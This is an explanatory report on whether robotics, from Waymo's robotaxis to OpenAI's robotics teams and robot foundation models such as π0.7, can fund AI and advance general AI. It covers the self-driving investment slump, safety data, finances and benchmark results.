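The last cause of delay had little to do with software. Lee compares a robotaxi to a mobile phone, which works only where the operator has coverage. In each new city, a robotaxi operator may need a licence, and it needs someone to retrieve empty cars that get stuck. Waymo also maps each area in detail before opening there. Its customers in Los Angeles still cannot ride to or from the main airport, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). An airport representative said that the cars would have to wait for a new automated train, which will open in February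 2027 at the earliest. In San Diego, drivers complain that robotaxis occupy public charging points, and city officials want more say over where the cars may go.

### The slump

The investment boom of 2021 ended within a year. In *A long cold winter is here for self driving cars*, Oreskovic (2022) cites a Crunchbase study of 14 self-driving companies that had recently gone public. On average, they had lost 81% of their value since listing. Velodyne, which made laser sensors, was down 95%, and Embark, which wrote software for driverless trucks, was down 97%.

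Argo AI closed in the same month, October 2022. Ford and Volkswagen had been its main backers, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Ford's managers had decided that profitable robotaxis were too far away and that driver-assistance systems were a better use of the money.

Cruise, which General Motors had bought in 2016, lasted longer. In October 2023 another driver's car knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco, which hit her and dragged her along the street. Cruise was slow to acknowledge the dragging. California withdrew Cruise's permit to operate without safety drivers, and the company soon stopped its driverless service nationwide. General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on them. It moved Cruise into the units that develop driver assistance for private cars, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025).

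The self-driving industry probably reached its low point in late 2023. In *I lost my license*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus cited Piekniewski's count that, after some $100 billion of investment, six companies had gone out of business and three more were struggling. Marcus expected an industry-wide winter if Alphabet, Google's parent company, stopped funding Waymo. He had also heard a rumour that Waymo needed hand-written rules for each short stretch of road, which would have made expanding to new cities expensive. Waymo's expansion since then makes the rumour hard to believe, at least in its strong form.

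Total AI funding also fell during the slump, but by much less. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey, reported private investment in AI of about $92 billion in 2022, 27% below the year before. Rising interest rates were hurting start-ups of every kind, so the trouble with self-driving cars can explain at most part of the drop. The total fell slightly again in 2023, but investment in generative AI, which includes language models and image generators, grew roughly eightfold to about $25 billion. In 2024 the total rose by more than 40%.

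So a robotics slump did not cause an AI winter, and language models rather than cars ended the decline. What would have happened without ChatGPT is much less clear. It appeared in November 2022, a month after Argo closed, when AI investment was already falling and self-driving, one of its most expensive applications, was discredited. Piekniewski's forecast might look much better if language models had arrived three years later. Self-driving cars could not have taken their place, because Waymo was still celebrating its first million miles without a driver in February 2023 and had very little revenue (Waymo, 2023).

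### What learned driving models changed

Early self-driving software consisted of many separate programs. One detected pedestrians, another tracked other cars, and another read traffic lights. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says this approach became impossible to maintain as the service grew. Waymo now uses fewer, larger neural networks, which learn from data what matters in a scene and rely less on engineers' assumptions.

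The main one is the Waymo Foundation Model, and Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains how it works. One part reacts quickly, combining input from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A slower part is a vision-language model, which relates images to words. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, so that it could draw on knowledge that driving data alone would rarely supply. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead, the lane beside it may be physically clear, but the slower part can signal that the car should turn round or take another route. A third part uses the output of the other two to predict what other road users will do and propose a path for the car.

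This model is too large to run in a vehicle, so Waymo trains smaller models to imitate it, a technique called distillation, and puts those in the cars. Other versions of the large model run the simulator and a "critic" that looks for poor driving in the fleet's recordings. When the critic flags a mistake, Waymo generates better ways of handling the situation, trains the driving model on them and tests the result in simulation. The simulated traffic reacts to what the car does, unlike traffic in a replayed recording.

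Waymo gives only part of the driving task to a neural network. A separate system checks each proposed path against traffic law and the limits of physics, and can reject it. Waymo also still uses lidar and maps. Tesla relies on cameras and a single network that turns images into steering and braking, an approach called end-to-end learning. In 2018 Piekniewski doubted that "a single person on Earth" still believed in that approach. Several of Waymo's competitors now depend on it, and if they succeed they could enter new cities more cheaply. Thirumalai regards the approach as a risk, although he has an obvious interest in saying so.

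Learned models probably made Waymo's recent growth possible, but its public record cannot show how much they contributed, because the company was also raising money, winning permits and buying cars in the same years.

### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo provided about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, a summary of a TechCrunch report. By February 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 a week in six metropolitan areas. In October it was providing more than 500,000 a week in 15 areas and hoped to reach a million by the end of the year, according to TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown*. The latest published figure at the start of December was still "more than 500,000", so that target looks ambitious.

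Waymo does not publish the size of its fleet in each city. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, reproduces Bloomberg estimates that total more than 3,600 cars at the beginning of September. San Francisco had over 1,200, Los Angeles over 900 and Phoenix over 500. These three cities had nearly three-quarters of the fleet, while several of the newer cities had only a few dozen cars each. About 500,000 rides a week would mean roughly 20 rides per car per day.

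The safety record is the strongest evidence in this case for the argument's first step. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, studied about 50 million of the company's miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers had, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Austin was the exception, with a higher crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers.

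These comparisons are limited to urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, as Quartz (2026) notes, and even after 271 million miles, deaths are too rare to support a firm conclusion about them. Crashes involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles County tripled in 2025, but the fleet was growing quickly, and the company reports that its crashes per million miles have fallen every year since 2023. The cars seem to drive more safely than people in the places where they operate, and they are an example of AI making a robot useful.

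Tesla is further behind than its early promises suggested. It started carrying paying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat who could intervene. It has since expanded, but it publishes much less about its service than Waymo does. In early 2024, Lee tried the driver-assistance system in Tesla's ordinary cars for 45 minutes in San Francisco and had to take over twice, once because the car was about to hit a plastic post. He had seen no mistakes in about three hours of Waymo rides. This is a small sample, and newer versions of Tesla's software may be considerably better.

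The other large services are in China. Baidu, the search company, reported that its Apollo Go service gave more than 250,000 driverless rides in its busiest week in the autumn of 2025, close to Waymo's weekly total at the time. Pony.ai, a competitor, lost about $275 million in 2024 on revenue of $75 million. Driverless taxis are now a real industry in two countries, but they don't yet make much profit that could fund other work.

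### Who paid for it

Alphabet does not publish separate accounts for Waymo but includes its results in Other Bets, a division that also contains an internet service. According to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026), Other Bets had revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $2.05 billion, up from $1.43 billion a year earlier. Revenue grew by only 8% in a year when Waymo's rides increased much faster, so either the other businesses shrank or fares fell. This makes the division's revenue a poor guide to Waymo's own sales, though it sets an upper limit on them of about $1.5 billion a year. Waymo has raised about $27 billion, according to EVMagz.

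Most of that money came in a few large rounds. Waymo raised $3.2 billion in 2020 and $2.5 billion in 2021, then announced no new round until it raised $5.6 billion in October 2024. In the years when Argo and Cruise failed, Waymo depended on Alphabet, whose Other Bets division lost more than $4 billion in 2023. Alphabet's income from search advertising kept Waymo operating, so in this case an established software business supported a robotics project.

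Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) announced a $16 billion funding round in February, led by three outside investment firms, that valued the company at $126 billion. But Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) notes an earlier report that Alphabet would supply $13 billion. If that is right, outsiders contributed about a fifth. The valuation shows that investors expect future profits, which supports only the weak form of the argument's second step.

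This support might not hold if other AI funding fell, because Alphabet is also one of the largest spenders on AI data centres. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $9.1 billion more than the cash its businesses generated, and its shares then had their worst day since the company went public. If Alphabet had to economise, Waymo would compete with those data centres for money. Waymo is looking for other sources, and Jayaprakash reports in *Alphabet's Waymo secures $5 billion term loan to accelerate expansion* that in October it borrowed $5 billion, its first debt, from lenders including PIMCO and Blackstone. Lenders care more about repayment than about excitement over AI, so the loan gives Waymo a little more independence. But the company still spends far more than it earns and must keep persuading investors or lenders to cover the difference.

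The third step has the least support here. Nobody outside Waymo knows what share of its spending has advanced AI beyond driving, because the company publishes no breakdown. Much of the money must go on cars, sensors, depots and staff. Waymo has shared some of its research, including a large collection of labelled sensor recordings, released in 2019, that university researchers have used to test methods for recognising objects and predicting their movement. But the best-documented transfer went the other way, from Gemini to the cars. In Waymo (2024), the company's head of research, Drago Anguelov, spoke of combining ideas from autonomous vehicles with innovation in generative AI to get a better driver.

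So far this supports Peter McCluskey's doubts about the third step. He did expect a boost to investors' confidence, but even that is doubtful for the years when it would have mattered most, because the cars were an embarrassment at the time.

### How quickly working machines spread

Lee thinks people who forecast robots keep making the same mistake. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, debate when AI could maintain and expand itself without people. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not be possible within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty years. Their disagreement about robots bears directly on how soon robots could earn large sums, though they don't discuss funding.

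Lee thinks anything physical takes longer than people expect. He once visited a university where small wheeled robots from Starship delivered lunches, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Six years later the company was much bigger, but its robots were still not everywhere. They had needed no great technical breakthrough, and he suspects that repairs, human labour and thin margins held them back. He says Waymo's technology works now, but the company will still need years to build the cars and get the permits before most taxis are driverless. He expects humanoid robots to take 10 to 20 years to go from a fully capable prototype to very large numbers of affordable machines.

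Cotra replies that the more important limit is cognitive. Thousands of humanoid robots already exist, and she thinks they are not very useful mainly because their "brains" are poor. She thinks the same was true of self-driving cars. Better general AI could therefore make existing machines useful fairly quickly, and if production were clearly doubling every year, she would expect to be able to extrapolate the trend, as people do with solar panels. Lee agrees that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production starts. But he doubts that anyone can predict when a robot will be reliable enough, because Waymo's software handled 99% of cases ten years ago and nobody could tell how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

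Waymo's history fits Cotra's account better until about 2020, while the software was not yet ready to drive alone, and Lee's account better since then. Six years after its driverless service opened to the public, the company has a few thousand cars. If new kinds of robot follow the same course, they will bring in money too slowly to replace AI funding that disappears in the next year or two. Only a business that is already growing, as Waymo is, could help that soon.

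Cotra's view is more hopeful about timing, but it implies that robots depend more closely on the rest of AI. If robots become useful because general models improve, a halt in that improvement would hold robots back too. Robots might still help AI through a funding shortage as engineers put existing models in more machines. They would help much less if researchers had run out of ideas.

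## OpenAI's robotics team and whether robots advance general AI

Waymo builds driverless cars to sell rides, so any benefit to the rest of AI is incidental. OpenAI worked on robots because it hoped they would help it reach its goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. It has closed its robotics team twice, in 2020 and in 2026, and both times it cited faster progress elsewhere in its research. This makes OpenAI the best available test of whether experience with robots advances AI itself, which is half of the argument's third step.

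### A hand that solved a Rubik's cube

In 2018 the team taught a commercially made robot hand with five fingers and 20 motor-driven joints to turn a block until a chosen face pointed the right way. Real robot hands are slow and break often, so the team trained the controlling neural network in simulation. The training used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn a reward. The network got the equivalent of about 100 years of practice in roughly 50 hours.

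*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes a much harder task. An ordinary puzzle-solving program worked out the moves, and the hand had to carry them out without dropping the cube. In training, the network received a reward for getting the cube closer to the next position, a bonus of 5 for reaching it and a penalty of 20 for dropping the cube.

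No simulated hand behaves quite like a real one. The team therefore varied the friction, gravity, lighting and many other properties of the simulation, so that the real world would look like one more variation. The researchers set the range of each property themselves in 2018, but had a program do it in 2019. Training began with a single simulated world, and from time to time the program set one property to the edge of its range and tested the network there. It widened the range if the network did well and narrowed it if the network did badly.

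This worked much better than setting the ranges by hand. On the block task, with equal training time and computing, a network trained with automatic ranges averaged 13.3 turns in a row on the real hand, out of a possible 50, compared with 2.7 for one trained with the researchers' own ranges. Variation mattered even more for the cameras. A vision network trained without it misjudged the cube's orientation by 4 degrees in simulation and by 129 degrees in reality, about what random guessing would give.

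The cube test was a sequence of 43 steps, enough to solve a thoroughly scrambled cube. In ten trials, the best network completed at least half the sequence six times and all of it twice. It used sensors inside the cube to track the angle of each face. When it had to use cameras instead, it got halfway in two trials and never finished.

Training ran for several months on 64 graphics chips and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each, and gave the network about 13,000 years of simulated practice. The hand kept working when the researchers put a rubber glove on it, tied fingers together or prodded the cube with a toy giraffe. But the skill was narrow and depended on the equipment. When the team ran its 2018 network again on the modified hand, it averaged 4 turns of the block, down from 18.8.

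### Why OpenAI closed the team

OpenAI stopped this work in October 2020. Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who had led the team, revealed this the following year on a Weights & Biases podcast, *What could make AI conscious?* He said that a lack of data had been holding robotics back. The team had expected to go very far with reinforcement learning and data the system generated itself, but he now believed that pre-training offered "100X cheaper IQ points". In pre-training, a model learns broad abilities from a simple task on a huge dataset, such as predicting the next word of a text, and robotics had no comparable dataset.

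Zaremba still believed in his team's approach and thought OpenAI would have continued the work if it had been a robotics company. OpenAI disbanded the team because its goal was to build AGI. A spokesperson gave a similar reason in VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*, saying that other methods, such as reinforcement learning from people's ratings of a model's answers, were producing faster progress.

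Zaremba said the team had gained plenty of insights for other projects, though he did not name any. The clearest legacy of the hand project is the people who worked on it. Eight of the 18 people who wrote the Rubik's cube paper also co-wrote OpenAI's 2021 paper on Codex, a language model that writes computer code, and one of them, Bob McGrew, later became chief research officer. OpenAI had already used the robot's training software to train a system that played the video game Dota 2. Robotics gave talented engineers practice at running very large experiments, but the Dota 2 project had done that too.

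OpenAI then progressed very quickly without robots. ChatGPT appeared two years after the team closed. Asked on the podcast what he would study if he could start afresh, Zaremba chose models that control how long they compute and work through problems in words. OpenAI released a model of roughly this kind, o1, in 2024, and in July 2025 an experimental successor solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Nothing public suggests that robot data contributed to this. We cannot know what OpenAI would have achieved with robots, but its record since 2020 is strong evidence that general AI could advance a long way without them.

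### The second team

OpenAI later rebuilt its robotics team, though accounts differ on when. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, dates the new team to 2024, when OpenAI announced a partnership with Figure, a maker of humanoid robots. Figure ended the partnership in February 2025 to develop its own AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots* dates the new team to January 2025 and traces it to OpenAI's research on simulating the world, which also led to the video generator Sora.

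The new team's purpose again went beyond selling robots. A job advertisement, OpenAI's *Control Systems Software Engineer, Robotics*, described it as "pushing towards AGI-level intelligence in dynamic, real-world settings". OpenAI also wanted its first robots to help skilled workers build infrastructure, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, hoped everyone would eventually have a personal robot. In October 2026 he confirmed that the company was developing a humanoid. According to Engadget's *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot*, he expected "a cool demo in 2027" and considered the robot's shape less important than its "brain". *OpenAI enters humanoid robot race as Altman teases demo for 2027* (2026) counted 27 open robotics jobs at the company that month.

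A few weeks later OpenAI dissolved the separate team, moving its robotics researchers into the main research group and its hardware engineers into the organisation that builds products. The change was so recent that Shao found an empty booth still reserved for OpenAI at a robotics conference in Austin.

OpenAI told Shao that it had not given up on robots. At the start of 2026, its researchers assumed the best approach was to build on video models like Sora. They then found that general models, including GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship, could control robots directly. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, took the move as a sign that OpenAI sees robotics as one more use of general intelligence and "no longer a special problem".

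An Nvidia study cited in Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026) offers some independent support for this. In simulation, an agent built on Astra succeeded at 74.8% of object-handling tasks, compared with 51% for the best specialised robot model in the ranking. Shi cautioned that language models are slow and run on distant servers, so he still sees a place for small models inside the robot. Russ Tedrake of MIT, who also runs a robotics company, pointed out that such companies have machines working in real factories and can learn from the data they collect there.

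Money may also have influenced the decision. OpenAI reportedly had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in its latest quarter, and Altman had told staff to drop "side quests". Sora was among the projects it abandoned.

If OpenAI is right about general models, knowledge passes mainly from general AI to robots. That undermines the hope that AI will learn something it lacks from robots. But it might help the financial half of the third step, because a manufacturer that runs its machines on Astra has to pay OpenAI to use it. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, said in September that tests of GPT-6 on its machines had gone well, according to a Reuters report relayed by Portfolio.hu. He hopes that GPT-7 will bring the real breakthrough. The consultant Georg Stieler thinks dependable commercial use would be years away even then.

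### The case for a body

The idea that intelligence needs a body is much older than OpenAI. Researchers on embodied cognition argue that thinking depends on moving through the world and acting on it. Rodney Brooks, who later kept the tally of self-driving forecasts, made a similar argument about AI in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990). He thought that the symbols in a program had no connection to what they stood for, and that researchers should build up intelligence from machines that could sense and move.

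An experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, published in 1963, supports part of this. They raised pairs of kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day on a small carousel. One kitten walked and pulled the carousel round while the other rode in a basket, so both saw much the same things. The walking kittens learned to put out their paws as a surface approached, but the riding kittens did not, so seeing was not enough without control over the movement. However, the riders caught up within days once they could walk freely, and the experiment tested a basic skill rather than reasoning. Children with type 2 spinal muscular atrophy, which prevents them from ever walking unaided, generally develop normal intelligence.

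Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025 and then left to found a company, makes a more specific argument. He thinks that models trained on text lack the understanding of the physical world that a small child has, and he offers a calculation to explain why. By the age of four a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 million bytes a second. The child has therefore taken in about

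16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes.

He estimates that this is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read.

LeCun's proposed remedy is a world model, a network that predicts the consequences of actions. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) he suggests that it should predict a summary of the next scene and leave out unpredictable details such as the movement of every leaf. An encoder *E* turns the current observation *x*ₜ into a summary, and a predictor *P* combines this with an action *a*ₜ to estimate the next summary:

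*ŝ*ₜ₊₁ = *P*(*E*(*x*ₜ), *a*ₜ).

Training reduces the difference between this estimate and *E*(*x*ₜ₊₁), the summary of what happened. A robot could then compare several courses of action and choose the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal.

This is an argument for learning from the physical world, but not necessarily for robots. LeCun's former colleagues at Meta tested the idea in *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025). They trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings to teach it the effects of actions. The model could then plan how robot arms should pick up and move objects in two laboratories where it had not been trained.

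### Robots as a source of data

The more practical case for robots is that AI developers may run out of text to train on. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that people had produced about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, a token being a word or part of one. They expected developers to have used all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. A large fleet of working robots would keep producing new recordings, and its customers would pay part of the cost.

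Companies are already collecting large amounts of such data. Portfolio.hu reports that Robbyant, a Chinese robotics firm, trained a model on 160,000 hours of material, including 50,000 hours of teleoperated robot movement. At LeCun's rate of 2 million bytes a second, 160,000 hours would be about ten times his figure for a language model's text. But the number of bytes does not measure how much a model can learn, because successive frames of a video are nearly identical, while a single word, as Zaremba noted on the podcast, carries a lot of information in a few bits. He expected video models to need far more computing than text models for this reason.

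Much physical data also comes from people. Another Chinese company, Spirit AI, hired 1,000 people to record everyday and industrial tasks, and ACE Robotics puts wearable sensors on shop and hotel workers to measure their movements and grip. Robots have an advantage over a camera on a shelf because they record their own commands together with the results, so a model can learn what happens when a robot pushes harder.

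But software also lets a model act and see what happens. A program either passes its tests or fails, and developers now use millions of such results to train models to write code and do mathematics. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives an example of learning by trial in software. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by exploring. Astra scored 62.7% with standard supporting software and 99.9% with software that let it reuse its earlier reasoning. On 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median person. While playing, it wrote down the games' mechanics as logical rules, which are a kind of world model.

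These games have no friction, slipping or breakage, so they are weak evidence about handling a wet glass. In 2025, McGrew told the newsletter Rational Optimist Society that manipulation was still the hard problem in making humanoids useful. Robots may well need physical data to become good at physical work, but the argument's third step also requires that data to improve AI at other things.

### What robot data does to a general model

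There is little direct evidence on whether robots advance general AI, and most of it concerns whether training on robot data makes models worse. Researchers usually take a model already trained on images and language, train it further on robot recordings, and test whether it has lost any earlier abilities.

The largest early test was Google's *PaLM-E* (Driess, Xia and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained language models on a mixture of robot data and ordinary images with text, then compared them with the originals on language tasks unrelated to robots. On tasks that involved writing text, the smallest model, with 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), lost 87.3% of its score, while the largest, with 562 billion, lost 3.9%. The mixture did not make the models better at language, although the harm almost disappeared in the largest one. The general data did make the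 models considerably better at planning for robots.

*ChatVLA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studied robot models that turn images and instructions into movements, and found that training them on robot recordings could overwrite the links between pictures and words they had learned earlier. The researchers reduced the damage by bringing back ordinary image-and-text data and using partly separate sections of the network for movement and understanding. Their model scored 47.2% on MMStar, a set of difficult questions about images, compared with a published score of 48.0% for the model they started from. With these changes, robot data did little harm and brought no visible gain.

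A more encouraging result comes from *Visual Embodied Brain* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which reports that a model trained partly on robot control improved by 5.6 points on MM-Vet, a test of general questions about images. But the model's training data also included general image questions and spatial reasoning exercises, which could easily account for the improvement.

These models, except the largest PaLM-E, are small compared with today's leading systems, and the experiments used modest amounts of robot data. Much more robot data might have effects that these experiments could not detect. A fair test would train two copies of a general model with the same amount of computing, one on robot recordings and the other on ordinary video, and compare them on mathematics, coding and scientific questions. No developer appears to have published such a comparison at the scale of a leading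 model.

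## Robot foundation models and the transfer of AI progress to machines

It is much easier to show that general AI has improved robots than that robots have improved general AI. Developers of language models found that one large network could learn many tasks from varied data, and robotics researchers have spent the past few years trying to do the same with robots. They call such a network a robot foundation model. The most common kind, the vision-language-action model, takes camera images and an instruction in words and produces movements. These models are the main reason to think the argument's first step, that AI makes robots more useful, holds outside driving.

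### From web data to a moving arm

π0.7, a model from the San Francisco start-up Physical Intelligence, is a good example because its developers have explained it in detail. The company released it in April 2026, and it was still the newest model named on the website of Physical Intelligence when the company opened a paid-for test service to outside developers in October. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, give its size as about 5 billion parameters, which is small for a modern AI model.

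About 4 billion of those parameters come from Gemma 3, a model that Google had already trained on text and images. Physical Intelligence uses Gemma as the "backbone" of its own model. Before any robot training, the backbone can connect the word "spoon" with pictures of spoons, and can often work out which object "the thing I would use to eat soup" refers to.

The next stage is training on movement. Most of the examples are recordings of teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely. Each recording pairs the camera images and the robot's joint positions with the movements that came next, and the model learns to predict those movements. The team recorded several types of robot in laboratories and in people's homes. It added public robot datasets, videos from cameras that people wore while doing chores, and ordinary exercises based on web data, such as answering questions about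 pictures.

A language model chooses one token at a time from a fixed list, but a robot arm moves continuously. To train the backbone, Physical Intelligence uses a method called FAST to compress a short stretch of movement into a few tokens, roughly as JPEG compresses a photograph. The backbone can then learn to predict movements much as it learned to predict words. FAST was itself trained on a million real action sequences, according to AI Engineer, a conference series that profiles AI companies.

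When the robot is running, a separate network of 860 million parameters, called the action expert, produces the movements by a method called flow matching. In training, the program blends a recorded movement *a* with random noise *ε*:

*x* = *τa* + (1 − *τ*)*ε*.

Here *τ* runs from 0, which is pure noise, to 1, which is the recording. The expert takes the blend as input and learns to predict *a* − *ε*, the direction from the noise towards the recording. To act, it starts from fresh noise and follows its predictions in five steps to produce a sequence of 50 commands. The random start is useful because there are often several good ways to move. For example, a robot can pick up a cup from the left or the right, but a network that had learned only the average of its examples would reach for the middle.

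On most of the company's robots, each batch of 50 commands lasts one second. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 while the model computes the next batch from new images, and it can tolerate a delay of about a quarter of a second. During training, corrections to the action expert do not pass back into the backbone. This should help protect what the backbone learned from the web. ChatVLA found that robot training can overwrite such knowledge.

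### Bad recordings, practice and coaching

Robot developers usually throw away clumsy recordings because a model that copies them becomes clumsy too. Ai and colleagues keep theirs and label each one with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and where the robot made a mistake. When the robot is working, its operators ask for high speed, a quality of 5 and no mistakes. The team tested this on laundry data by adding slower and sloppier recordings in stages. A model trained without the labels could get worse as the dataset grew, while the model trained with them kept improving.

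The prompt can also include a picture of what the scene should look like a few seconds later, for example with the gripper on the fridge handle. These pictures come from a second model, which Physical Intelligence adapted from an existing image generator, so robots have gained another ability from general-purpose AI.

The company's earlier models needed fine-tuning, meaning extra training on one task, to do difficult tasks well. Some versions of its previous model had each practised a single task by reinforcement learning, and π0.7 learned partly from recordings of their attempts. It then made espresso, folded laundry and built cardboard boxes about as well as these specialists, and was faster at building boxes and folding a mixed pile of laundry. It performed worse when trained without any recordings of earlier models. Customers can still fine-tune the models on their own data.

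This makes a working robot somewhat useful as a source of training data, at least for its own maker. Ultra, which packs warehouse orders with robots running Physical Intelligence's models, has people step in when a robot needs help and uses their interventions as new training examples. Coaching takes even less work. The researchers talked π0.7 through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, with instructions such as "open the air fryer", although they had no robot recordings of the task. They then trained a version of the model to give itself these instructions, and it did about as well as it had with the coach.

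Physical Intelligence has borrowed much from the rest of AI, including its backbone, image generator and much of its training method. But the company had to collect its own data on movement, because web pages contain plenty of recipes but no record of how a robot arm's joints should move to peel a zucchini.

Better language models therefore do not automatically make better robots. ameliakmichael, in *how frontier ai models could leapfrog*, calls the link weak. Robot developers use language model backbones to understand commands and recognise objects, and fairly small models are already good enough at both. *ScaleVLA* (2026) suggests much the same. It compares a robot model with 552 billion parameters, about 100 times as many as π0.7, with versions that have smaller backbones. The largest model had the highest average on every simulated benchmark, but on five difficult two-armed tasks in heavily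 varied scenes it succeeded 24.4% of the time, against 22.1% for the best smaller version. On an assembly task, no version scored above 1.3%.

### What the models can do

Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training, and 60 to 80% of the time on new tasks or on a familiar task with a new robot. They also tested it in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. The rooms were cluttered, with many other things the robot could have done, and π0.7 followed sequences of three to six instructions clearly better than the company's earlier models.

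In the most interesting experiment, π0.7 folded shirts with a pair of UR5e arms and succeeded 80% of the time, although none of its folding data came from those arms. Nearly all of it came from small, light arms, and the UR5e arms are longer and much heavier. The model approached the cloth from straight above, which suits the heavier arms, whereas operators of the small arms usually tilt the gripper. Ten of the company's best teleoperators, who averaged 375 hours of experience, tried the same task on the UR5e arms, which were new to them too, and succeeded 80.6% of the time.

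So the model matched skilled people who were also new to the machine. This is a real transfer of skill, and it could save companies money by letting them record demonstrations on cheap arms and use them on industrial ones. But matching those people is a low standard for a laundry, where someone folding by hand would almost never fail. The researchers also acknowledge that they cannot be sure which tasks are new to the model, because there is so much data that similar movements may appear in it under another label.

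Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, from March 2025, has a much larger backbone, the general model Gemini 2.0. After fine-tuning on a few thousand demonstrations of each task, it completed six long, fiddly tasks 79% of the time on average. It had to fold an origami fox in one of them and pack a lunch box in another, and it packed the lunch box in every trial. It also learned short new tasks from 100 demonstrations or fewer. Most of these tests used the same type of robot that the training data came from.

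Generalist, another American start-up, is trying to make the demonstrations even shorter. Portfolio.hu reports that Generalist's GEN-1.5 model can do 60% of simple tasks after a demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. If a worker could show a robot a new job in ten seconds, switching between jobs would cost very little, but a robot that cannot do 40% of simple tasks would still need the worker nearby.

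Skild AI of Pittsburgh is harder to compare with the others because its best-known results concern walking. It trained one network in simulation on many different robot bodies, and the network kept real robots moving after engineers jammed a joint or removed part of a leg. A robot that can do this is less likely to fall over in a warehouse, but it must also be able to pick things up to be worth buying.

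Some evidence also comes from ordinary workplaces. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) relays Physical Intelligence's claim that π0.6, the model before π0.7, ran a laundry robot without help 92% of the time and packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse. If the first figure refers to working time, the robot needed a person for about five minutes in every hour. One person could perhaps look after several such robots, as long as they did not all need help at once.

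### General models at the controls

A general model such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude can also direct a robot, using its camera images to write a short program or issue commands. Earlier in 2026 this did not work very well. Researchers at Nvidia and three American universities tested twelve leading models, and none could write programs in a single attempt that were as reliable as those written by people, according to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks*. The models did better when they had repeated attempts and ready-made commands to build on.

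The results had changed by the autumn. Many of the new ones use RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks for one arm with a two-fingered gripper. The robot models tested in *RoboLab* (2026) had been trained on real-world recordings of the same type of arm. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), Astra succeeded at 57.1% of the tasks, FLUX 3 Action, the best robot model in the comparison, at 42.9%, and Physical Intelligence's π0.5 at 28.0%.

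*On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) reports that AMP1, an agent running on Claude Opus 5.5, scored 82.8%. AMP1's score varied by only about three points depending on how requests were phrased, while vague instructions lowered FLUX 3 Action's score to 28.4% and π0.5's to 15.2%. But much of AMP1's success comes from the software around the language model. A different agent, also running on Opus 5.5, had scored 25.3% on a subset of 30 tasks.

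These averages depend heavily on which tasks the test includes. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* examines RoboDojo, another benchmark, where Astra briefly had the highest average across 42 simulated tasks. Astra did very well on tasks that needed knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. It struggled with tasks that needed precise movements, such as putting tubes into a rack, which the specialised models did better. If the benchmark had included a few more tasks that needed precise movements, another model would have ranked first.

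Unitree has described its GPT-6 tests only as encouraging. According to the Ukrainian financial site Minfin, which retells a Reuters report, Wang Xingxing would count it as a breakthrough if a robot could do 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar places when someone tells it what to do.

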